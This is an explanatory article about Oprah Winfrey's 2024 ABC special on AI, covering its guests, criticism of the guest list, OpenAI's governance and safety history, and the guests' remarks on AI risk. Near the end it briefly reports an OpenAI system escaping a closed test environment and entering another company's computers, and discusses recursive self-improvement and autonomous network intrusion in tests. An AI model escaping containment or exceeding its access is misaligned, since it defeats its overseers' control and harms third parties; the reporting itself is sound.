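# Oprah Winfrey's 2024 ABC special "AI and the Future of Us"

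## What ABC announced and where AI stood in September 2024

"AI and the Future of Us: An Oprah Winfrey Special" was a one-hour programme about artificial intelligence that the American network ABC broadcast on Thursday 12 September 2024 and put on the streaming service Hulu the next day. Oprah Winfrey, who hosted a daytime talk show for 25 years, interviewed seven people: Sam Altman, head of the company that makes ChatGPT; Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates; the YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee; the campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin; the FBI's director, Christopher Wray; and the novelist Marilynne Robinson. Critics objected to the guest list before the broadcast. Winfrey took up the subject again with Harris and Raskin in 2026.

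ABC announced the special on 29 August, the date on Disney's *Oprah Winfrey To Host New Primetime Special* (2024). ABC's *Watch 'AI and the Future of Us'* gave the aim as "demystifying the technology" and giving viewers a "serious, entertaining and meaningful base" for understanding it. Winfrey's company, Harpo Productions, made the programme, and she and Josh Tyrangiel of Backstory Partners were its executive producers. ABC scheduled 63 minutes for it, from 8:00 to 9:03 p.m. Eastern time. The streaming version, Disney+'s *AI and the Future of Us* (2024), runs 45 minutes, and the other 18 were presumably advertising. ABC billed Harris and Raskin as a pair, which makes six interviews, averaging at most seven and a half minutes each.

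ABC's own announcement and the evening's television listings in The Pop Culturists' *What's On Tonight (Thursday)* (2024) give the broadcast date as Thursday 12 September, and the business news site Quartz reported afterwards that the special "aired Thursday evening". Two published accounts give other dates, and both are wrong. MediaPost's *Key Takeaways From Oprah Winfrey's AI Special*, which was based on a preview that ABC supplied in advance, gives Tuesday 17 September at 8 p.m. ABC showed the season premiere of "Dancing with the Stars" that evening, according to Disney's *'Dancing with the Stars' Is Top Program of the Night* (2024). The network's Tuesday schedule had the dance show at 8 and the drama "High Potential" at 10, which left no room for a prime-time repeat of the special, and there is no sign of one at another hour. Cape Argus' *AI risks and realities* (2024), a South African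 article from mid-October, gives 10 September. ABC was showing the presidential debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump that night, with a preview programme at 8 p.m., as Good Morning America told its audience beforehand.

### The technology

By 2024, most people who talked about "AI" meant generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of such material. Chatbots are built on large language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can write its own text, one word at a time. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a large language model further trained to answer questions and follow instructions.

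A deepfake is AI-made video, image or sound in which a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Deepfakes were the part of the subject most likely to reach viewers who had never used a chatbot, because scammers can send them to anyone.

ABC also promised a discussion of "superintelligent AI", meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field. No such system existed in September 2024. OpenAI's stated goal was less ambitious. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as a person in all areas.

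### The seven guests

| Guest | Position in September 2024 | What ABC said the guest would talk about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI | How AI works, in layman's terms; the personal responsibility of AI executives |
| Bill Gates | Co-founder of Microsoft, chair of the Gates Foundation | Coming changes in science, health and education; a "once-in-a-century" effect on the job market |
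| Marques Brownlee | YouTube creator and technology reviewer | Demonstrations of what AI can do |
| Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin | Co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology | The risks of powerful and superintelligent AI, and why to confront them now |
| Christopher Wray | Director of the FBI | How criminals and foreign adversaries use AI |
| Marilynne Robinson | Pulitzer Prize-winning novelist | AI's threat to human values, and how people might resist its convenience |

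Altman had the most to gain or lose. He had run the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015, according to the biography ABC gave the press, Disney's *Sam Altman* (2024). By the week of the broadcast, OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion from investors at a $150 billion valuation, Quartz noted, citing Bloomberg. A sale of employees' shares in late 2023 had valued the company at $86 billion. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. He therefore had more at stake in the company's standing, and in the rules governments might write for it, than in its share price.

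Gates was connected to OpenAI through Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in the company in January 2023. Crouse (2023), in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*, reported that Microsoft owned 49 percent of OpenAI's for-profit arm and licensed OpenAI's technology. ABC's announcement introduced Gates as Microsoft's co-founder but did not mention the investment, so anyone relying only on the announcement could have taken him and Altman for unconnected experts.

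Harris and Raskin's nonprofit, the Center for Humane Technology, campaigns on the harms of social media and AI, and an hour of prime time gave them a large platform. They first met Winfrey as guests on the special, according to Audible's *Our AI Town Hall with Oprah Winfrey*. Wray ran the agency that investigates the crimes ABC wanted him to describe, so he knew the cases and had a reason to stress them. Neither Brownlee nor Robinson worked for an AI developer, though Brownlee made his living from public interest in new technology.

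### Winfrey's starting point

Winfrey was open about being a beginner with AI. In an interview with ABC's breakfast show that aired on the morning of the broadcast, she called herself "the surrogate viewer" because if she did not know the answer to something, millions of people watching did not know it either. Najib and Dunn (2024) report in *Oprah Winfrey discusses her experience using AI* that she had not encountered AI until her first conversation with Altman. As he listed what it could do, she told herself "don't be scared" and that she could get the ChatGPT app. Her first request was for Airbnb listings for a friend, and she found the speed of the answer "miraculous". She told the Washington Post that she was soon "using it for everything".

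Winfrey, who stood in for the viewer, had learned about AI from the head of the company whose product she then began using. He was also the guest ABC had billed to explain how the technology works. She therefore had little independent knowledge with which to challenge him on a technical point, though this does not make her credulous, and her remarks before the broadcast were far from promotional.

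In the Post interview, quoted by Quartz, Winfrey hoped AI would give every child a personal tutor that worked at the child's pace. She also expected it to take over doctors' paperwork. Her doctor friends had complained for years that so much of their work was clerical, and she thought they would now have time to touch their patients and "actually see them".

Winfrey worried about deception and government. She said people would have to develop a "suspicion muscle" for judging whether what they saw was real, a prospect she disliked because "there's no peace in suspicion." On regulation, she told the Post, "I don't have a lot of faith." She compared AI to the car, which did a great deal of damage before people decided it needed seat belts and speed limits. She told Good Morning America that social media was an example of a technology society had dealt with too late. She hoped the interview with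 Altman would be "an alert."

### What a viewer needed to know about OpenAI

OpenAI's board announced on 17 November 2023, ten months before the broadcast, that it had dismissed Altman (OpenAI, 2023). The board said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it no longer had confidence in him, but it did not say what he had been less than candid about. The technology news site Decrypt, in its article about the special, wrongly dated the firing to 2022; it happened in 2023, according to the company's statement and an Associated Press report the next day (O'Brien, 2023). OpenAI's staff rebelled, and late on 21 November the company announced an agreement in principle for his return, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). He formally resumed the post on 29 November.

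Three of the four directors who had removed Altman left the board: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had publicly regretted his vote. Adam D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, as chair, and the economist Larry Summers. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that the review had found that the old board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

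In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI more intelligent than themselves. "We don't have a solution," the company admitted at the time, and it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved it and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

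*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team. They said the team never received anything near the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One added that nobody had ever defined the pledge, which could have meant 5 percent a year for four years or almost nothing until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources disagreed about when the shortage became serious, but Leike had publicly complained of "struggling for compute", so the evidence for a shortage is not all anonymous.

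Altman conceded that Leike was right and that there was "a lot more to do". According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said its other research groups would continue the work. In a longer reply, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for rigorous testing of the models then in development, whereas Superalignment, the disbanded team, had looked for ways to control much stronger systems that did not yet exist. At the end of the month, Altman announced that he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee, which Fortune (2024) said had the same mandate as the team he had just dismantled.

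In the special, Altman called on government to learn to test AI systems for safety. Quartz contrasted that call with the end of Superalignment. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Altman had already been arguing for testing in May. But ending Superalignment did make OpenAI's promises less credible. Its credibility suffered again that same month, when the news site Vox revealed that departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known of the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

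When the special aired, a California bill, SB 1047, was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. It would have required developers of large AI models, and the firms that rent them computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, according to Newsom's summary in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). Developers would also have had to be able to shut down models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, the day before ABC announced the special. The vote was 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

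OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks because these are national security matters and the agencies have the expertise. It added that state laws would create a patchwork of rules and that this one might drive engineers and companies out of California. The company named federal measures it supported, including a bill to give the new US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, and accepted a role for states on narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

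Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, seventeen days after the special. His reason differed from OpenAI's main objection. He wrote that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, so it could give the public a "false sense of security". OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with what Altman said to Winfrey. But Congress had passed no such rules, and the company was asking for them while opposing a safety bill that needed only Newsom's signature.

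The federal government had only voluntary arrangements with AI companies. On 29 August, the same day as ABC's announcement, the AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release for research and testing. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

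Two weeks later, on the day of the broadcast, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. The company said it had given the institute early access to a research version.

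## The objections to the guest list before the broadcast

The objections began within a day of ABC's announcement. Benj Edwards collected several for the technology news site Ars Technica, and his report reached a wider audience through excerpts such as Slashdot's *Oprah's Upcoming AI Television Special Sparks Outrage Among Tech Critics*. The people he quoted already doubted that generative AI was useful, worried about its environmental impact and thought its makers had infringed copyright on a large scale.

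Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter "Blood in the Machine", called the special an "extended sales pitch" for a faltering industry whose bubble was about to burst. Talk of a bubble was common that month. Ed Zitron, a public relations consultant who also writes a newsletter, called 2 August "Black Friday" for the AI boom. His *Burst Damage* describes how a week of poor results from the big technology companies led the Guardian, CNN and the Atlantic to ask whether the bubble was popping. OpenAI was hardly in decline, since it was seeking money at nearly twice its valuation of late 2023. But Merchant's main charge does not depend on the state of the market, because giving executives an hour of prime time to describe their own products helps sales in good years too.

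Karla Ortiz, an artist who was suing several AI companies and so had a publicly known stake in the issue, made the most detailed complaint in a long thread on X on Friday 30 August. She wrote that the special would be many viewers' first information about generative AI and was shaping up to be "a misinformed marketing event starring vested interests". She added that some of those interests faced lawsuits and that the guests ignored the harm generative AI was doing to communities "NOW".

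She also objected to "the experts who are not experts". ABC had invited this objection. Disney promised "Key Technology Experts" in the heading of its press release, and in her promotional video, which Schwartz quoted in *Oprah, Sam Altman, and MKBHD walk into a TV show about AI*, Winfrey said she had gathered "some of our country's leading experts to answer all of our questions". Further down, the release described the guests as some of the most "important and powerful people in AI". That description fits Altman and Gates, though it is about power rather than expertise. It does not fit Robinson, a novelist and an authority on fiction, or Wray, the director of the FBI and an authority on crime. Nobody on the list studied AI at a university.

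Ortiz had alternatives in mind. A commenter on Slashdot listed four accounts that she had linked to, so the names come second-hand:

- Timnit Gebru is the founder and executive director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), according to Tech Policy Press' *Through to Thriving*.
- Alex Hanna, a sociologist of technology and labour, is DAIR's director of research.
- Emily Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. She and Hanna wrote the book *The AI Con* and host a podcast that mocks AI hype, as 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna* notes.
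- The fourth account, @ravenben, appears to belong to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago.

The commenter dismissed most of Ortiz's candidates as "AI ethicist malcontents" and suggested the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng instead, or one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind large language models. Another reader replied that a few malcontents might not be bad on a programme with so many open supporters of AI. Both had a point. Ortiz's candidates had the research credentials that ABC's guests lacked, but at least three of the four were committed opponents of the industry, and a panel of them would have been one-sided too.

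Zitron wrote that Brownlee, the YouTube reviewer whom ABC had booked to demonstrate AI products, should be "absolutely ashamed of himself", and called the show a "disgraceful thing to be associated with". On 4 September John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called this criticism a "jackassed take". He asked readers to imagine Brownlee turning down network television because the producers had not booked enough critics of AI. Gruber added that guests on such programmes probably don't know who else is taking part, and that the producers would have shot dozens of hours of interviews for a one-hour show.

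Gruber's defence of Brownlee is convincing, but he was less careful when he wrote that the critics had not "even seen clips from the show", because ABC had released a promotional video with the announcement. The A.V. Club's *Regular human being Oprah is going to teach us all about AI* considered the video and still found the show "weirdly weighted" towards how great AI was going to be. Its writer also saw in the video that Winfrey shared ordinary people's worries, and decided to stay sceptical until the special aired.

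### Anil Dash's predictions

Anil Dash, a technology entrepreneur and blogger, did not wait. On 31 August he published *How Oprah will screw up the AI story* (2024), in which he said plainly that he had neither seen the programme nor talked to anyone who had. He thought its shortcomings were predictable anyway. The post makes twelve predictions:

1. Only recent, commercial generative systems built on large language models would count as "AI", mostly ones in which Altman and Gates had a financial interest. The decades of learning systems before them would get little or no mention.
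2. Nobody would discuss public ownership or control of AI.
3. Government efforts to build AI would come up only as an arms race with China, although public money, through universities and the military, had paid for most AI research in American history.
4. The risks under discussion would be the "replacing" of people in creative jobs and contrived future scenarios such as AGI, which the guests would define as OpenAI and other companies do.
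5. Nobody would speak for labour, although nearly every set Winfrey had worked on was a union shop. Viewers would not hear that young workers were taking up union organising faster than AI. Nor would they hear about what Dash saw as attacks on labour in the guise of innovation, among them gig work, cryptocurrency and the metaverse.
6. The word "consent" would not come up in connection with training data or surveillance data, and neither would the idea.
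7. Nobody would mention that large companies had broken the law to get data, or had rewritten their terms of service so that billions of users had to contribute to training.
8. Speakers would call the false statements that chatbots produce "hallucinations", in Dash's view a dishonest marketing term, when they should call them defects. They would not mention any duty to sell software that works reliably.
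9. Nobody would mention that armed forces and militarised police used AI models to decide whom to kill, or that "the AI makes the decision" was a way of escaping blame.
10. Nobody would appear who had lost a relative to such a system, or had seen one targeted for sentencing or violence.
11. The programme would ignore how loosely people use the term "AI", which can mean anything from better lighting in phone photos to picking targets for missile strikes.
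12. Winfrey would close in the same "feel-good" manner in which, Dash wrote, she had once given a platform to dangerous opponents of vaccination.

In seven of these (2, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11), Dash predicts only that something would be missing. Such predictions are easy to get right, because six interviews in 45 minutes will leave out most of any subject. A researcher worried about AI-designed pathogens could have written an equally long list of things Winfrey was unlikely to mention. Dash took more of a risk in predicting that viewers would hear talk of China, the word "hallucinations" and an uplifting close. His fourth prediction already looked doubtful, because ABC had announced two days earlier that Wray would talk about criminals and foreign adversaries, who are neither a threat to creative jobs nor a future scenario. In the seventh, he states as fact something that was still in dispute,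 since lawsuits over training data, including Ortiz's, were pending.

His last prediction was about Winfrey's record and had little to do with the guests. Readers on Slashdot also brought up her record, and one recalled that she had given the world Dr. Phil and Dr. Oz, who became famous on her talk show. That history is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it is a weak basis for predicting what an FBI director will say.

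### Did Winfrey have a financial interest?

Dash also wrote that Winfrey was making "a commercial for some AI vendors" without disclosing whether she had any financial interest. He offered no evidence that she had one, and none has emerged since. The announcement did not mention her investments.

What is known about Winfrey's investments weakly suggests that she has no financial stake in AI. The investor database Pipeseed's *Oprah Winfrey* lists more than six startup investments, with food, health care and nutrition as the main themes. Such databases are often incomplete, and one that tracks startups would not show shares in a listed company such as Microsoft.

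Winfrey's behaviour six months earlier is better evidence that she had no hidden stake in an AI company. In March 2024 ABC broadcast her special on prescription weight-loss drugs. She had been on the board of WeightWatchers, which had begun to supply such drugs, for nearly ten years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oprah reveals the real reason she resigned from WeightWatchers* (2024), she left the board because of the special and donated her stock to the National Museum of African American History and Culture so that nobody could accuse her of profiting from the programme. Hiding a stake in an AI company would have been a foolish risk so soon after she had taken those steps in public. This is an argument from character, though, and a brief statement from Harpo would have settled the matter.

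Winfrey later went into business with Amazon, which sells AI. On 27 April 2026, nineteen months after the special, Amazon announced a multi-year deal with Harpo that covers her podcast, the library of her talk show and her book club (Amazon, 2026). The deal has no bearing on what she owned in 2024.

### Counting the guests

The charge of industry bias can be checked against ABC's list, at least roughly.

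| Connection to AI | Guests | People | Interviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct stake in a company that sells it | Altman, Gates | 2 | 2 |
| Reviews technology for a living | Brownlee | 1 | 1 |
| Campaign on the harms of technology | Harris, Raskin | 2 | 1 |
| Investigates crimes that involve it | Wray | 1 | 1 |
| Writes on its threat to human values | Robinson | 1 | 1 |
| Academic AI researcher | None | 0 | 0 |
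| Working visual artist | None | 0 | 0 |
| Union representative | None | 0 | 0 |

Two of the seven guests had a direct stake, and four did not sell AI and were there to talk about its dangers. If Brownlee's demonstrations count on the industry's side, the six interviews split evenly, three to three. ABC's descriptions of the interviews were gloomier than the phrase "sales pitch" suggests. Brownlee's promised only marvels, but the other five mention a danger or a burden, including Altman's, on the responsibility of executives, and Gates's, on jobs.

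So the list was not stacked by number, but the critics had a better case about the roles ABC assigned. ABC asked Altman to explain how AI works and Gates to describe its benefits, so the guests with the most to gain would supply the basic facts, and nobody on the list had the technical standing to correct them. The list also had gaps. Robinson was a working artist of a kind, but ABC had asked her about human values, which left the copyright dispute with no obvious spokesperson. However, the release introduced the list with "including", so other people might still have appeared.

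Before the broadcast, people who replied to the objections mostly pointed to the names on the guest list. MediaPost's *Oprah Seeks To Spread Some Intelligence About Artificial Intelligence* credited Winfrey with "an attempt at balance", though its first example was, oddly, Brownlee. In *Oprah's AI Special Reveals Where Humanity is Headed*, the futurist Robert Tucker welcomed the inclusion of some of AI's "toughest critics", meaning Robinson, Harris and Raskin. He hoped Winfrey would take Altman to task, because the technology was largely unregulated and company leaders had to weigh profit against safety. Tucker was not very independent, though. His closing sentence, which calls the special "serious, entertaining and meaningful" and part of a great global conversation, repeats ABC's press release with a few words changed.

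### Why Harris and Raskin did not satisfy the critics

Gruber thought the presence of "obvious critics and skeptics" was enough to answer the charge. Ortiz disagreed, because the people she wanted to hear from had fallen out with the campaigners focused on future risks more than a year earlier.

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper critical of large language models, published a reply on 31 March, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported. According to the summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of AI come from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability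 and exploitative labour practices. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that hypothetical, long-term risks distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She also complained, according to AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, that Google and Microsoft were about to dominate the market, that creative workers might lose their jobs, and that companies were overstating what their products could do.

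On this view, a warning about superintelligent AI can even help the companies, because it makes their products sound more powerful and places the harm in the future. Altman lent this suspicion some support in May 2023, when he signed a one-sentence public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), a columnist criticised the statement for drawing attention away from propaganda and bias, harms that people could already demonstrate. If the head of OpenAI could sign such a warning, booking two more people to issue one did not put an opponent of OpenAI on the programme.

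The argument has weaknesses. A danger can be real even if a company finds it convenient to talk about, and society can regulate present harms while preparing for later ones. ABC billed Harris and Raskin to talk about "powerful and superintelligent AI", but they were also concerned with present harms. They had campaigned about social media for years, and Tucker described the manipulation of behaviour and opinion by language models and recommendation algorithms as one of their main themes.

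The critics' objection is harder to apply to Wray, since the crimes he investigated were already happening. But he could not have satisfied them either, because the culprits in his cases were criminals and foreign governments. Ortiz, Dash and the 2023 reply called for discussion of the AI companies' own conduct, a subject ABC had not assigned to anyone: how the companies got their training data, how they treated workers and what they claimed for their products.

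## What the guests said about the risks of AI

Winfrey opened the special by telling viewers that AI was "still beyond our control and to a great extent, our understanding". Quartz quoted her as saying that people would be living with a technology that could be "our ally as well as our rival". Altman was her first guest, and Robinson was her last.

There seems to be no published transcript, so anyone who has not streamed the programme depends on press reports, which vary in quality. MediaPost printed long answers from ABC's preview, some of which may have been cut from the broadcast. Global Village Space's *Oprah Winfrey Explores AI, Skepticism, and Potential in Special Interview*, TechBriefly and Cape Argus cover many of the same moments and raise the same objections. All three probably rewrote the same article, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

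### Altman on how AI works

Altman said that OpenAI shows its system a thousand words in a sequence and has it predict what comes next. In learning to do this, he said, the system "learns the underlying concepts". His description of the training is undisputed, but Cape Argus reported that many experts reject the claim that the system learns concepts, and Global Village Space accused Altman of overstating what AI could do. On this view, chatbots are "simply statistical machines" that pick up patterns in data and can only make informed guesses.

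The two descriptions are compatible. A model is trained to predict the next word, and Altman was making a claim about what it builds internally to do that well. Suppose a model has to complete "17 plus 25 equals" and thousands of similar lines. It can memorise the sums in its training data or learn to add, but only learning to add will work on new sums.

Researchers can look inside a model to find out which of the two has happened. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without showing it a board or the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to describe a different position, the model's predictions changed to fit it.

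Othello is a small, self-contained game, so the experiment supports Altman's claim in one case but doesn't prove it for everything ChatGPT writes about. It also doesn't show that a model has intentions. But the critics' phrase "informed guesses" now looks less accurate than Altman's "concepts". By September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

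### Altman on trust and government testing

Ten months after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, Winfrey asked him why people should trust him. According to Global Village Space, he avoided a direct answer and said that OpenAI was working to build trust over time. He had previously said, more bluntly, that people should not trust him or any other single person to make sure AI benefits the world. That was the better answer, because it raises the question of who else should be checking that it does.

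Winfrey brought up a headline that had called Altman "the most powerful and dangerous man in the world". He disagreed with the label but said he felt the responsibility, TechBriefly reported. Omar Gallaga wrote in *Oprah Meets AI*, his review of the special for Book and Film Globe, that Altman seemed to know AI could go horribly wrong. Altman still expected its usefulness to outweigh its drawbacks.

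Sam Altman proposed the government as an outside check, saying it should work out how to test AI systems for safety "like we do for aircraft or new medicines". He said this was already happening, presumably referring to OpenAI's recent testing agreement. In the fuller answer that MediaPost printed, he added that getting good at testing now would make it easier to settle the regulatory framework later.

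Altman's proposal was weaker than the aircraft and drug regulation he compared it to. A regulator must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it, and must approve a new medicine before a drug company can market it. Those tests are binding because the regulator can refuse approval. Altman wanted the tests first and left the power to refuse for later. At the time, his company was opposing SB 1047, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported.

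Two years later, the federal approach still relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed commitments with President Trump under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

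Altman stunned Winfrey by telling her that he talked to someone in government every few days, according to *Oprah's New "Favorite Thing"* (2024), a comment by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy. In MediaPost's excerpt, his list of topics begins with American leadership, data centres and the supply of chips, and safety and testing come later. The "partnership" he wanted between AI companies and governments was therefore partly about building more AI.

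### Altman's example of moving too fast

Winfrey asked Altman whether AI was developing too quickly. According to MediaPost's excerpts, he said it would be moving too fast if OpenAI made a system that was better at AI research than the entire company, and someone could push a button and tell it to "improve really fast".

AI researchers think of changes to how a model works or learns, run experiments to see which changes help, and use the results to train the next model. Their pace depends partly on how fast they can think and write code. If a model did this work better than people, it could design a successor that was better still at research, which could then design another. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The experiments would still need chips, electricity and time, which would limit the process. But people might not have properly examined each new system before it designed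 the next.

The example Altman gave Winfrey set a very high threshold. No company had such a system in 2024, so by his standard none was moving too fast.

OpenAI has since adopted part of the example as a goal. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had met its target of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents finished, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. Agents that fail at more than half of such tasks are a long way from outperforming all of OpenAI, but their success rate had doubled since March, when it was 23 percent.

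Altman's 2026 remarks on the pace of AI development were stricter than his answer to Winfrey. He told Fortune that OpenAI must be willing to pause, slow down or hold back its most powerful systems until it can make a convincing safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In Altman's view, it must cover whether people can control and monitor the system and whether the system follows their intentions.

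By then one of OpenAI's systems had escaped from a closed test environment and got into another company's computers, which Altman described as OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. The company had also paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. This gives OpenAI a rule for when to stop, which the push-button example did not. Much depends on who judges the safety case. Altman also called for common standards across AI companies.

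When asked in 2024 what kept him up at night, Sam Altman named "the rate of change in the world, in the economy", according to Shibu's *ChatGPT's Sam Altman Says This Is the One Thing Keeps Him Up*. He said the change had not arrived yet, but that this was no reason for complacency. He added that even if ChatGPT were safe enough, OpenAI could not control how quickly people adopted it. This is only partly true, since OpenAI decides when to release its products and what to charge for them.

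Altman was also hopeful. He told Winfrey he wanted people to be limited only by their imagination in ten years' time. He said someone who wanted a house could design it with an AI, which would then invent robots to build it.

### Brownlee's demonstrations

Brownlee showed Winfrey sample footage from Sora, OpenAI's then-unreleased video generator. He pointed out flaws that still showed the videos were AI-generated, but Winfrey was more impressed by how sophisticated they had become, Global Village Space reported. Her reaction was the safer guide for viewers, because developers keep removing such flaws and few people scrolling through their phones are looking for them.

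Brownlee then gave a second demonstration, in which he cloned his own voice. A voice-cloning program learns the pitch, accent and rhythm of a person's speech from a recording and can then read any text in that voice. Brownlee asked Winfrey for a phrase. According to Book and Film Globe, a convincing copy of his voice said "Peter Piper picked a peck of pickled peppers" seconds later, and Winfrey swore in response, though ABC bleeped it out.

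This was a better test than the Sora footage because Winfrey chose the words, so Brownlee could not play something he had prepared. It was also closer to how a fraudster would use the technology, since someone who phones a grandmother in her grandson's voice has to be able to answer whatever she asks.

### Wray on crime and elections

Wray described watching a video of himself saying things he had never said. He then discussed sextortion, in which criminals now use AI to make the compromising pictures. The usual advice never to send anyone an intimate photo does not protect against this, because criminals may need only an ordinary picture from a social media page.

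Global Village Space adds that sextortion cases rose 178 percent between 2022 and 2023, but it gives no source for the figure and does not attribute it to Wray. The figure also appears to cover all sextortion, so it does not measure how much of the rise was due to AI.

With the presidential election less than eight weeks away, Wray warned that a seemingly ordinary American on social media could be a foreign intelligence officer. AI can write fluent posts for thousands of fake accounts at little cost, although spies did not need it to open them.

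Wray said that AI was currently most useful for taking "JV criminals and making them varsity", according to MediaPost. Junior varsity is an American school's second team and varsity is its first, so he meant that AI was turning mediocre criminals into good ones. He feared that elite criminals would eventually find an AI sophisticated enough to improve them too. He said this was "not here yet" but was coming faster than he would like.

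It has come much closer since. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Both models broke in without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company should be harder to attack. But both models did original security research during the tests, the kind of work that could help an elite attacker.

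Wray said little about remedies. He told Winfrey that he would leave legislation to the legislators, but that the law had not kept up with the technology.

### Harris and Raskin on the race to build powerful AI

ABC had promised that Harris and Raskin would talk about superintelligent AI, but their part of the programme got little press coverage. MediaPost, Quartz and SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, all quote other guests but neither of them. The entertainment site Laughing Place describes "a pair of interviewees", presumably Harris and Raskin, who were truly frightened of what unregulated AI might do but seemed to have no goal for preventing it.

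Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin's general argument is easier to establish than their exact words. According to the Center for Humane Technology's notes for a later episode of their podcast, the special offered an introduction to "the AI Dilemma", the title of a talk they first gave in early 2023, before the launch of GPT-4. According to the Singju Post, which published a transcript of the talk, they argued that existing AI could already do catastrophic damage to society and that companies were racing to release it without adequate safety measures.

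*Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces part of a March 2023 NBC interview in which Harris explained the race. He compared the launch of ChatGPT to "firing the starting gun". Every other company then concluded that it would lose to Microsoft if it did not release its own AI. By this argument, even a company that would prefer to spend another year on testing has a reason to hurry, because it expects its competitors not to wait.

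Raskin later applied this reasoning to AI that improves AI, the subject of Altman's example. In the Masters of Scale podcast interview *The race no one can win*, he said that whoever achieved this first could "out-hack" all their enemies, possibly shut down their AI systems and dominate weapons development. Altman had presented the button as something a sensible company would leave alone, but by Raskin's account, a company or a government might press it anyway for fear that a rival would do so first.

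Laughing Place complained that the guests from the Center for Humane Technology had no visible goal. That may be a fair criticism of the broadcast, but they had a proposal ready the next day. The Center's *Press & Media* page lists a Fox News Radio interview for 13 September entitled "We Need Laws Where Companies Are Held Accountable For Harms Created By A.I." Harris also told CNBC that companies had not been liable for potential harm from AI.

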